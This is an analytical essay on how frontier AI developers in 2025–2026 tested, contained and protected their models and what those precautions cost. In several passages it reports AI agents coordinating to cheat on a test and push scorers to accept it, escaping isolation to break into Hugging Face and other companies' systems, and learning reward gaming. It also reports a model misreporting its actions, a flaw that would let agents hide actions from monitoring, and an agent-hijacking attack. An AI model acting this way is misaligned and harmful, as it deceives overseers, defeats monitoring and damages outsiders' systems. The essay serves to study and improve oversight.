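OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the first intrusion into Hugging Face, and it accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May, so they repaired the systems without understanding what the agents had been doing. The company had no reliable way to get the warning from testing to the people who could stop the work.

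OpenAI had also reduced its safeguards for the test so that staff could measure what the models could do. In the technical report published alongside its summary, OpenAI (2026) concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company was monitoring customers' use of its models more effectively than the work of a stronger agent in its own laboratory. This judgement is made with hindsight, but it points to an inexpensive improvement. Testers may have to switch off refusals and filters to measure an ability, but they can still leave on the monitoring that alerts staff.

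Isolation failed partly because the agents' separate test machines depended on shared internal services. If one of those services has wider access than the machines that use it, the machines are only as isolated as that service. Engineers can miss this even when they check each test machine carefully.

The test encouraged persistence. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, 93 per cent were among these 198. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, and that some took greater risks as they spent more effort. Training may have made this worse, because OpenAI had sometimes rewarded a model for finishing a task by improper means. A developer can reduce the pressure by giving the model an acceptable way to report that it can't solve a task.

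OpenAI also found that probing of the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. This supports METR's case for monitoring models during training. But OpenAI found the trend after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, and staff using the earlier tools might have missed it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides an outside view. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used the message board. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the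 test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the sightings in May and the alert in June. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of why it did not act sooner.

Other developers have reported similar failures. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet and entered real companies' systems without authorisation. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. These companies have different staff and computer systems, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to one careless team at OpenAI.

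### Securing the test environment first

These incidents complicate the case for early testing, because the tests themselves put outsiders at risk. But skipping the July evaluation would not have removed the behaviour, which had already appeared in training. The agents would probably have shown it later, in another job that gave them computers and a difficult goal.

Containment has to come before elicitation, because the test environment has to hold a model that is using its full capabilities with its safeguards removed. A developer should therefore secure the environment before the first serious test of hacking or autonomy, and check it again before testing a stronger model. The precautions that Anthropic described in May 2024, such as reviewing a model's use of tools by hand, suited small numbers of weak agents, but people can't read the messages of 1,200 agents as they arrive.

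A weak model may stay inside the environment only because it lacks the skill to get out, so building the environment early does not prove that it works. Developers need to attack it themselves, using skilled people or automated tools. After pausing some of its model work, OpenAI announced plans for regular automated security tests of its research systems, tighter limits on networks and access, closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and a central team for responding to incidents.

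According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, developers also have to train models to stay within their instructions when a task is impossible, and check for this during training. OpenAI now plans to run such checks from the first stage of training through evaluation.

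Smaller developers can put off most of this work. A company in METR's cheap tier can begin with tests in which a model only answers questions, since a model without tools can't break into anything. The risk changes when the company gives a model a computer to use, so by then it should have a secure place to run those tests, either its own or an outside evaluator's. It can use its forecasts of when its models will cross METR's thresholds to decide when to start building one.

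## Turning on protections before a threshold is shown to be crossed

Even a well-contained test that draws out everything a model can do may not settle whether the model is dangerous. A developer can come away with one of three findings:

- The tests show that risk is low. For example, the model fails at tasks that any weapon-maker would have to manage, even after testers have tried hard to help it succeed.
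- The tests show that risk is high. For example, novices using the model complete difficult laboratory work that similar novices without it cannot.
- The tests show neither. The model does too well for anyone to rule out danger, but nobody has shown that its ability would help in a real attack.

What an if-then policy requires is clear when risk is plainly low or plainly high. In most of the important decisions since May 2025, the developer could not show at the outset that risk was either low or high.

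### How quick tests lead into the zone of ambiguity

Anthropic calls this middle range the zone of ambiguity. It had expected the evidence to become clear when a model reached a capability threshold, so that it could protect its own models and use the same evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models approached thresholds and the company could not tell whether they had passed them.

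Quick tests can leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a model fails one, that is decent evidence that it is safe, so a pass removes an argument for safety while giving only weak evidence of danger. Even if a model can answer a virologist's questions about a failed experiment, a beginner using it may still ask the wrong question, misread the answer or contaminate the sample.

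Models' scores on biology tests rose quickly. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below the expert level on the same kind of test to comfortably above it within a year. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight developers' biological tests and found that models had rapidly reached the top of all the publicly described benchmarks, including those designed to measure practical laboratory skill.

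A developer can spend a long time unable to tell whether its models have crossed a threshold. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3 protections, and in February 2026 it still had no strong evidence that the risk was high. If effective compute grows 10x a year, it grows 5.6x in those nine months, which is nearly all of Anthropic's original 6x safety buffer.

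### Deciding without knowing

A developer that can't tell whether a model is dangerous still has to decide whether to protect it. Protection is worth its cost when:

p × H × s > C

Here p is the probability that the unprotected model leads to a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, H is the harm, s is the share of that harm the protection would prevent, and C is the cost of the protection, including running the filters and turning away customers with harmless requests.

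Suppose a set of filters costs $50 million a year and would prevent half (s) of the $200 billion in harm (H) from a catastrophe. The cost and effectiveness are invented, but the harm is on the scale of the hundreds of billions of dollars that Anthropic used to define a catastrophe in 2023. Half the harm is $100 billion, so the filters are worth having if the annual probability of the catastrophe (p) is above 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000.

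But nobody knows p anywhere near that precisely. If p is 1 in 1,000, the filters prevent $100 million of expected harm a year, twice their cost. If p is 1 in 10,000, they prevent $10 million, a fifth of their cost. Careful experts could easily disagree by that much, and there is no history of AI-assisted biological catastrophes to show who is right.

We can split p into q, the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, and a, the chance that, if it does, somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe within the year. Capability tests provide evidence about q but almost none about a, which depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack and how many of them have the money, materials and patience. The table shows the expected harm that the filters prevent each year for a developer that puts q at 20 per cent and for one that is certain its model has the ability.

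| Chance of a catastrophe if the model has the ability (a) | q = 20% | q = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40,000 | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 1 in 4,000 | $5 million | $25 million |
| 1 in 400 | $50 million | $250 million |
| 1 in 40 | $500 million | $2.5 billion |

Proof that the model is dangerous multiplies the benefit by five, while moving down one row multiplies it by ten. With these numbers, proof would change the decision only if a is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 400. Below that range, the filters aren't worth $50 million even if the model is certainly dangerous. Above it, they are worth that much even if the chance that the model is dangerous is only 20 per cent. A developer that waits for a definitive capability test may therefore be waiting for a result that matters less to the decision than a better estimate of a.

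If half of the attackers whom the filters would have stopped can switch to another company's unprotected model, s falls from 50 to 25 per cent and the break-even value of p doubles to 1 in 1,000. The rule also includes harm to everyone, most of which would fall on people outside the company, so a developer that counted only its own losses would turn on protections much later.

### What Anthropic knew about Claude Opus 4

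Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 protections, but it had improved on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work. Anthropic then decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them.

That model was Claude Opus 4. It did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses, and some outside red-teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic also had results from a small trial in which people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Those who used Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer errors that would have ruined the plan.

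Each group in that trial had only 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Even so, it was more than the competition had. The institute's comparison listed no human trial for any of the other six developers it covered, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. (OpenAI had published a text-based study of an older model in January 2024.)

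Evidence from real laboratories was even more limited. In 2024 Anthropic had run a pilot in which eight people, some with Claude's help, carried out basic biology procedures. It found no sign that Claude made a difference. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, which weakened the reassuring assumption that beginners would be incapable of lab work.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. A company notice, quoted in the comments on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, called the step "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 at the same launch, because its improvements had not brought it close to the threshold. It also concluded that Opus 4 did not need the stricter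 ASL-4 protections. Anthropic was thus willing to say that risk was low where it thought it could, and left open only whether Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold.

The protections did not cover everyone with access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms through which Anthropic collects human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges on these platforms. The chance that any one of them was trying to make a weapon was presumably small, but Anthropic left this large gap open for eleven months after announcing the precaution. In the decision rule, s was lower than Anthropic thought when it decided.

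### OpenAI's decisions on biology and hacking

OpenAI took a similar step two months after Anthropic. By April 2025 it had concluded that its models were approaching "high" risk in biology, according to the forum post *How to Solve AI Biosecurity*. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as having reached that level. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was doing so as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

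In February 2026 OpenAI took the same approach to hacking. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model it launched as "High" in cybersecurity, as a precaution.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the top level of the company's scale for cybersecurity. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. It limited access to the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

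OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a definite answer in 25 days, while Anthropic had no definite answer about biological weapons after nine months. The difference probably has more to do with the subject than with the companies. Testers can let a model attack a copy of a real computer system and see whether it gets in, but they can't ask a model or a volunteer to make a biological weapon. They have to use harmless substitutes and then argue about how much the results mean. In cybersecurity, developers may therefore need to rely on precaution only briefly before they get a definite answer, but in biology they should expect to rely on it for much longer.

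### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

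Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks were separate from each other and used harmless materials. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

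The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

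The trial supported only weak conclusions because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some results suggested that AI helped. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model,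 and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences that beginners could not identify as wrong.

Computer-based trials have been less reassuring. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, reports that non-experts with AI models beat a group with only internet access on nearly all the biology tasks in its study, and beat domain experts on several. The longest tasks took up to 13 hours, but none involved handling real materials. This study and Anthropic's planning trial suggest that by mid-2025 models helped beginners a lot with computer-based tasks but much less with lab work.

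The Hong trial is decent evidence against a dramatic effect from AI, but it doesn't show that the risk was low. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement from AI. The pooled estimate makes a fivefold effect very unlikely for beginners using mid-2025 models, but it does not exclude a doubling.

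This evidence also covers only one kind of attacker, the novice. The forum post *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and would come first. This is plausible because an expert can notice when a model suggests the wrong sequence. Hong and colleagues make a similar point in explaining why their results differ from those of trained scientists who have used AI successfully.

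### Whether this was the trial Anthropic supported

In February 2026 Anthropic said it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" with ambiguous results. It did not name the trial, but this was very probably the Hong trial. In September 2025 Anthropic had said it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. The Forum and Sentinel Bio both funded Hong and colleagues, who also thank four people at Anthropic for their help.

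None of these documents states outright that the two are the same. On 24 February, six days after the date on the paper, a member of Anthropic's staff described the trial's results as forthcoming, which suggests they are different, though he may have written that passage earlier. Industry funding is not a strong reason to distrust the result, because the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the participants started work.

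### Why slow studies describe old models

The participants finished on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, several versions after the Opus 4 that participants had used for most of the trial. If effective compute grew 10x a year, it would have increased about 4.5x between the first session and the date of the paper. Under its original policy, Anthropic would have had to retest a model after an increase of that size.

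One of the trial's authors writes in a personal post for METR (2026) that a developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, but a careful trial can take many weeks. This one took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during that time.

If the results persuade a developer to lower q for Claude Opus 4 from 20 to 5 per cent, then under the decision rule and the invented costs above, filters on that model are worthwhile only if a is at least 1 in 100. The developer might well switch them off. But in February 2026 its main decision is about Opus 4.6, and the trial doesn't show how much of the reduction in q still applies to that model.

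The author proposes running such trials about every six months, alongside quick tests of each new model. Researchers could then check whether the quick tests still predict what people can do in a laboratory. Adding another model to a trial is fairly easy once the participants are in place. This approach would work only for decisions that a developer can reverse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the filters after a worrying trial result, but a company that has published the weights can't.

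Trials with experts will be slower, because experts are harder to recruit than students and success is difficult to define when the task is to invent something new. The period of ambiguity may therefore last even longer for Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns well-funded teams developing novel weapons.

### When a developer says the risk is low

A company can avoid taking precautions by deciding that it has shown the risk to be low. The company largely decides how much evidence it needs to show this, and outside reviewers have disagreed with some of these conclusions.

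Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from automated research as "very low". METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report with access to some unpublished material and concluded that it did not adequately support the rating, citing significant problems with the argument's rigour. METR's objection does not mean that the risk was high, but on METR's reading, Anthropic was nearer to the zone of ambiguity than it had claimed.

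Anthropic drew similar criticism for its later finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that this finding relied heavily on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. If three experts find a model unhelpful, that is some reassurance, but it is a small basis for ruling out a danger that might come from a team with millions of dollars.

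In the February report, Anthropic was more cautious about weapons than about automated research. It called the risk of novel weapons low "but with substantial uncertainty", and the risk of known ones "very low but not negligible". The rating for known weapons takes the ASL-3 protections into account, so it doesn't show that the models would be safe without them.

### Whether precaution weakens the warning

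The main argument against acting without proof is that it makes public warnings less convincing. Anthropic accepts that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act. "We can't rule it out" is a weak argument for getting a government to impose costs on every developer, and it becomes less persuasive each time a company uses it and nothing terrible happens. Successful precautions make this worse, because a filter that stops an attack also removes the evidence of the danger.

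If Anthropic had waited in May 2025 for the large trial's results before turning on the extra protections, it would have gone nine months without them and then received an inconclusive answer. If the answer had been alarming, it would still have needed time to build the filters. In the METR post, the trial's author advises companies to have tested safeguards ready before a trial finds an urgent need for them. Using safeguards early also gives a company time to reduce the number of harmless scientific questions they block.

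The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. Putting filters on one's own model costs relatively little, and in the example above a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000 was enough to justify it. A worldwide slowdown would cost far more, so asking for one requires much stronger evidence. A company can consistently add filters while admitting that it can't yet justify calling for a slowdown. It damages its credibility mainly if it presents the filters as proof that its model has crossed the threshold.

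Precaution can also produce evidence. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes a long report that Anthropic published in September 2026 on misuse of its models. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, said it contained "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models. Such examples are evidence about a, the part of the calculation that no capability test can measure, and a company can gather them only by monitoring how people use its models. The evidence is still mostly Anthropic's own account, and an attempt to misuse Claude does not prove that Claude's help would have been decisive.

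On balance, the case for acting first is stronger where the protection is cheap and the developer can undo it. Developers have neglected the second condition. In May 2025 Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to ordinary protections if further tests showed that it was below the threshold. By July 2026, Anthropic was promising to maintain or strengthen the ASL-3 protections over time. That may well be right for stronger models, but the company had not published what test result would have led it to relax them. If a developer sets such a condition when it turns a protection on, sceptics have a reason to believe that the precaution depends on evidence.

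## What early testing and protection cost in money, staff and delay

Developers rarely publish what their precautions cost in money. They more often give a share of staff, a percentage of extra computation or a number of days, and most of these figures come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their own work. The figure of $50 million a year for filters, which may be worth having at a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000, was invented as an example.

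### Staff and the work they leave behind

In May 2024 Nick Joseph told 80,000 Hours that 8 per cent of Anthropic's staff worked on security, protecting model weights, employees' computers and the company's other secrets. He counted separately the teams that built evaluations or studied how to make models behave as intended, so the full share working on safety and security was higher. The figure is now more than two years old and measures only effort, whereas Joseph preferred to judge a company by whether it could deploy a model safely.

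A headcount also understates the burden of precautions, because the people who do this work are hard to replace. Joseph said that people and time were probably Anthropic's main bottlenecks, and that it had quite a lot of computing power and data. When the best elicitation researchers spend a month on tests, the company pays their salaries and loses a month of their work on the next model.

In April 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had returned by early summer. If the engineers were away for three months and each cost the company $500,000 a year (both invented figures), their time cost about $19 million.

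The work they set aside may have been a larger loss. Anthropic's product teams stopped developing most new features, so part of that loss fell on customers, who had to wait for those features.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The company's August statement doesn't give a headcount. OpenAI was also losing experienced people. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) lists the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and a former leader of its safety teams, Sandhini Agarwal, among recent departures. If much of a company's institutional capacity depends on what its staff know, it has to pay to rebuild some of it when they leave.

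### The price of a round of tests

Automated tests are cheap for a frontier developer. Anthropic's placeholder autonomy tasks would have used at most about $50,000 of computing per round in 2023. Creating the tests takes more work than running them, but a company can reuse them on several models until they become too easy.

A round of expert red-teaming appears to have no public price. Anthropic expected the work to take many dozens of hours per topic. A hundred hours at an invented rate of $300 an hour would cost $30,000, so the fee is probably a smaller problem than finding enough people who know both the weapons and the models.

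Trials with novices are more expensive. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 participants could each attend 39 four-hour sessions, a total of up to 23,868 hours. At an illustrative rate of $25 an hour, that time alone would cost almost $600,000. The trial also needed a laboratory, materials and trained staff for eight weeks, and a team of four worked on it for more than a year.

Even if the total came to several million dollars, it would be small next to the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Money is therefore a weak reason for a leading developer to skip such a trial, though it could be a strong one for a start-up. Several developers can also split the cost, as they did for this trial through the Frontier Model Forum, but splitting it doesn't reduce the delay.

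### How long testers get

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months between the end of training and its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving some staff and outside testers only days to test its models, and that some o3 testers had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient and that it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

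Both accounts could be right. Automation saves a lot of time, as it did when Anthropic automated the attacks on its own filters. But a week is too short to recruit novices and train them to work safely in a laboratory, and an outside expert may need more than a week just to learn a new model's strengths. A company that cuts testing from months to days is keeping the quick tests, which in biology now provide little evidence of how dangerous a model is.

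Six months of testing would also be a long delay now. If effective compute grows 10x a year, models that finish training as the tests end would have about 3.2 times the effective compute of the tested model. The better remedy is to start testing before training ends and to give outside testers early copies.

OpenAI has since lengthened some of the process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. Staff also write safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. OpenAI accepts that these requirements slow its releases, but it doesn't say by how many days or how much of that time outsiders get.

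Taxpayers fund some of the outside testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI's team had early access to ChatGPT Agent and kept testing it after release. The team found two new security flaws and combined them with a trick that hijacks an AI agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using.

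CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker and changed its mind only after further analysis. With a shorter deadline, the team might have concluded they were harmless. The public paid for this work, and OpenAI and its customers were the first to benefit.

Testing takes staff time at independent groups. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups had not verified the fixes. Verifying them would have required another round of access and work.

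Anthropic has also made outside cyber testing more laborious, for good reason. Since August 2026, it has asked organisations that test its unreleased models without full cyber safeguards to isolate the test environment and check it before every evaluation. Testers should first have the model look for ways to escape, under close human supervision, and they should also confirm that each task has a solution. A monitor then has to watch every run. A large company can do this work more easily than a small non-profit, so stricter containment may reduce the number of outsiders who can test the most dangerous models.

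### Extra computation and refused requests

Safeguards cost money for as long as a model is in use. The best-documented example is Anthropic's weapons filters, which are themselves AI models. The company's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filters added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run Claude and raised its refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

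For a company that spends a hypothetical $1 billion a year on answering customers, a 23.7 per cent overhead adds $237 million. Using that figure instead of $50 million in the decision rule for precautions raises the risk needed to justify the filters from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 420. Refusing 0.38 per cent of a billion exchanges would also mean 3.8 million refusals, nearly all of them to people with no interest in weapons.

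Anthropic then greatly reduced the computation the filters needed. In a January 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a light filter screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more computation. The paper reports a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on ordinary traffic, or half a million refusals per billion exchanges. It also reports a fortyfold saving in computation, but that is relative to a heavier filter built for the new study, so it doesn't mean that the original 23.7 per cent overhead fell fortyfold.

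This is good evidence for starting early on software protections. A company that had waited for proof of danger would have had to launch the expensive version, and its customers would have faced the extra refusals while engineers improved it.

Monitoring a developer's own agents is a newer expense. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that inspects a model's internal activity at every token it produces and sends anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference it monitors, though the figure varies widely between kinds of work.

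Monitoring adds 20 per cent to the cost of the inference it covers, so monitoring a quarter of all inference would add 5 per cent to the total bill. OpenAI began by monitoring its riskiest internal work and by November was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external uses. Its total overhead has therefore probably risen, unless it has also made the monitors cheaper.

The monitors also take up staff attention. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The new rule makes staff less likely to dismiss a real warning, as they did in June, but researchers will sometimes lose a run because a false alert took too long to rule out.

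OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks on GPT-6 Astra may also slow, pause or stop customers' legitimate work, including long tasks and some with no obvious connection to hacking. People using ChatGPT or Codex, its coding tool, may be able to review a paused action and continue, but if a customer's own software calls the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI expected the checks to disrupt more work at launch than it ultimately intends, and planned to reduce the disruption over time.

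Limiting Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers also costs OpenAI sales. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees selling its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI hasn't put a figure on the lost sales. Security teams outside the group also have to find flaws in their own systems without the strongest model.

### The work that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

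Most of the large delays in 2026 involved reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. The tasks and the simulated computers they run on are called environments. A model can learn to cheat if its environments reward cheating, and it may attack real systems if an environment is not properly isolated.

| Company and time in 2026 | What stopped | What happened next |
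|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | It discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview | It resumed from an earlier copy with corrected environments |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to training environments, for about a month | It rebuilt the system and made every repaired environment pass a new review |
| Anthropic, April to early summer | Most new product features | Most teams went back after meeting their security goals |
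| Anthropic, after the July disclosures | Cyber tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | By 31 August it had resumed the tests and most of the training, with some environments still paused |
| OpenAI, after the July breach | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks | It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
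| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | It restarted the run but held back some smaller experiments |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | It resumed both after 11 days |
| OpenAI, October | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It was still describing the model as held back in mid-November |

OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't give a figure. Its two training pauses lasted a total of 25 days. If effective compute grows 10x a year, it grows by a factor of 1.17 in 25 days. This overstates OpenAI's loss, because smaller experiments and other work continued during the August pause. OpenAI could also have used the chips freed by the pauses for other jobs.

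Even on the high estimate, the growth lost by stopping for 25 days was much less than a 6x safety buffer is meant to allow for. A pause of this length is manageable for a large developer, though it may not feel that way to a company whose rivals are still training.

Some of the changes made during the pauses are permanent. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet. It has built simulated online environments and a large indexed store of saved web pages so that models can still practise using the web, and it has to keep that store current and useful. One of the company's security engineers said in September that thousands of researchers build, change and test training environments, which need many different tools and resources. This makes it difficult to cut all the environments off from the internet.

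Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier told Fortune that disconnecting data centres would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI seems to avoid the worst of this burden by disconnecting the models and leaving its staff where they are. Nobody outside the company yet knows how much this has slowed its research.

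### Costs of precaution and costs of falling short

Some of this spending, staff time and delay came from precautions that worked as planned, and some came from inadequate preparation. One way to separate the two is to ask whether the company would still have needed the money, staff or time if everything had gone to plan.

The delay to Astra mostly meets that standard. OpenAI slowed development until it had suitable safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company's own framework required this. A developer that adopts such a rule should expect some weeks of delay and can include them in its schedule.

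Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said of the August pause that pacing AI development means developers take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay for a fixed period.

The 11-day pause in September fails the test. OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models to look for other problems after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. If the system had been configured correctly, OpenAI would have kept training.

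The two-week pause in the summer falls into both categories. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the breach at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra, and the two weeks can't be divided between them. OpenAI would have needed stronger isolation for Astra anyway, so the breach probably brought forward some of the spending and made all of it more disruptive.

Anthropic's work in April responded to problems it already had, although it came before the incidents that the company disclosed in July. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It was also producing training environments faster than staff could check them, and some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which might teach them to hide it. During the month-long freeze, the company flagged over 10 per cent of the environments it was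 using because of cheating, broken tasks or other faults. The freeze would not have been necessary if reviews had kept pace with production.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a cost of precaution for a different reason, which is that the tests found safety problems. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model gave up less easily on hard tasks than its predecessor but was more deceptive in tests, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tried to use outside tools even when that could create a safety risk. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the standard for staying within its authorisation. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," she said (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

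By then OpenAI had paid to train the model. If it can repair the faults and release the model later, it loses some months of sales, and customers wait longer for an agent that gives up less easily. If it never releases the model, it loses more, though it keeps whatever the researchers learned. Press reports in September said OpenAI had scrapped the release, while OpenAI's November account suggests it wanted more time.

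Planned precautions mainly burden the company and its customers, who have some choice about accepting them. When preparations fall short, outsiders bear a burden too. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Each organisation presumably had to work out what the agents had done and whether its own systems were still safe. No developer's accounts include those hours.

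### Whether earlier spending would have been cheaper

A few details support the view that hiring a few more security engineers in 2025 would have cost much less than the pauses in 2026. When Anthropic noticed in February that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, it lost three days of training. It had noticed similar behaviour in Claude Sonnet 3.7 only late in training, when going back would have meant discarding much more work. Undoing a fault means losing the training done since the last good copy of the model, so monitoring during training reduces the loss by catching faults sooner.

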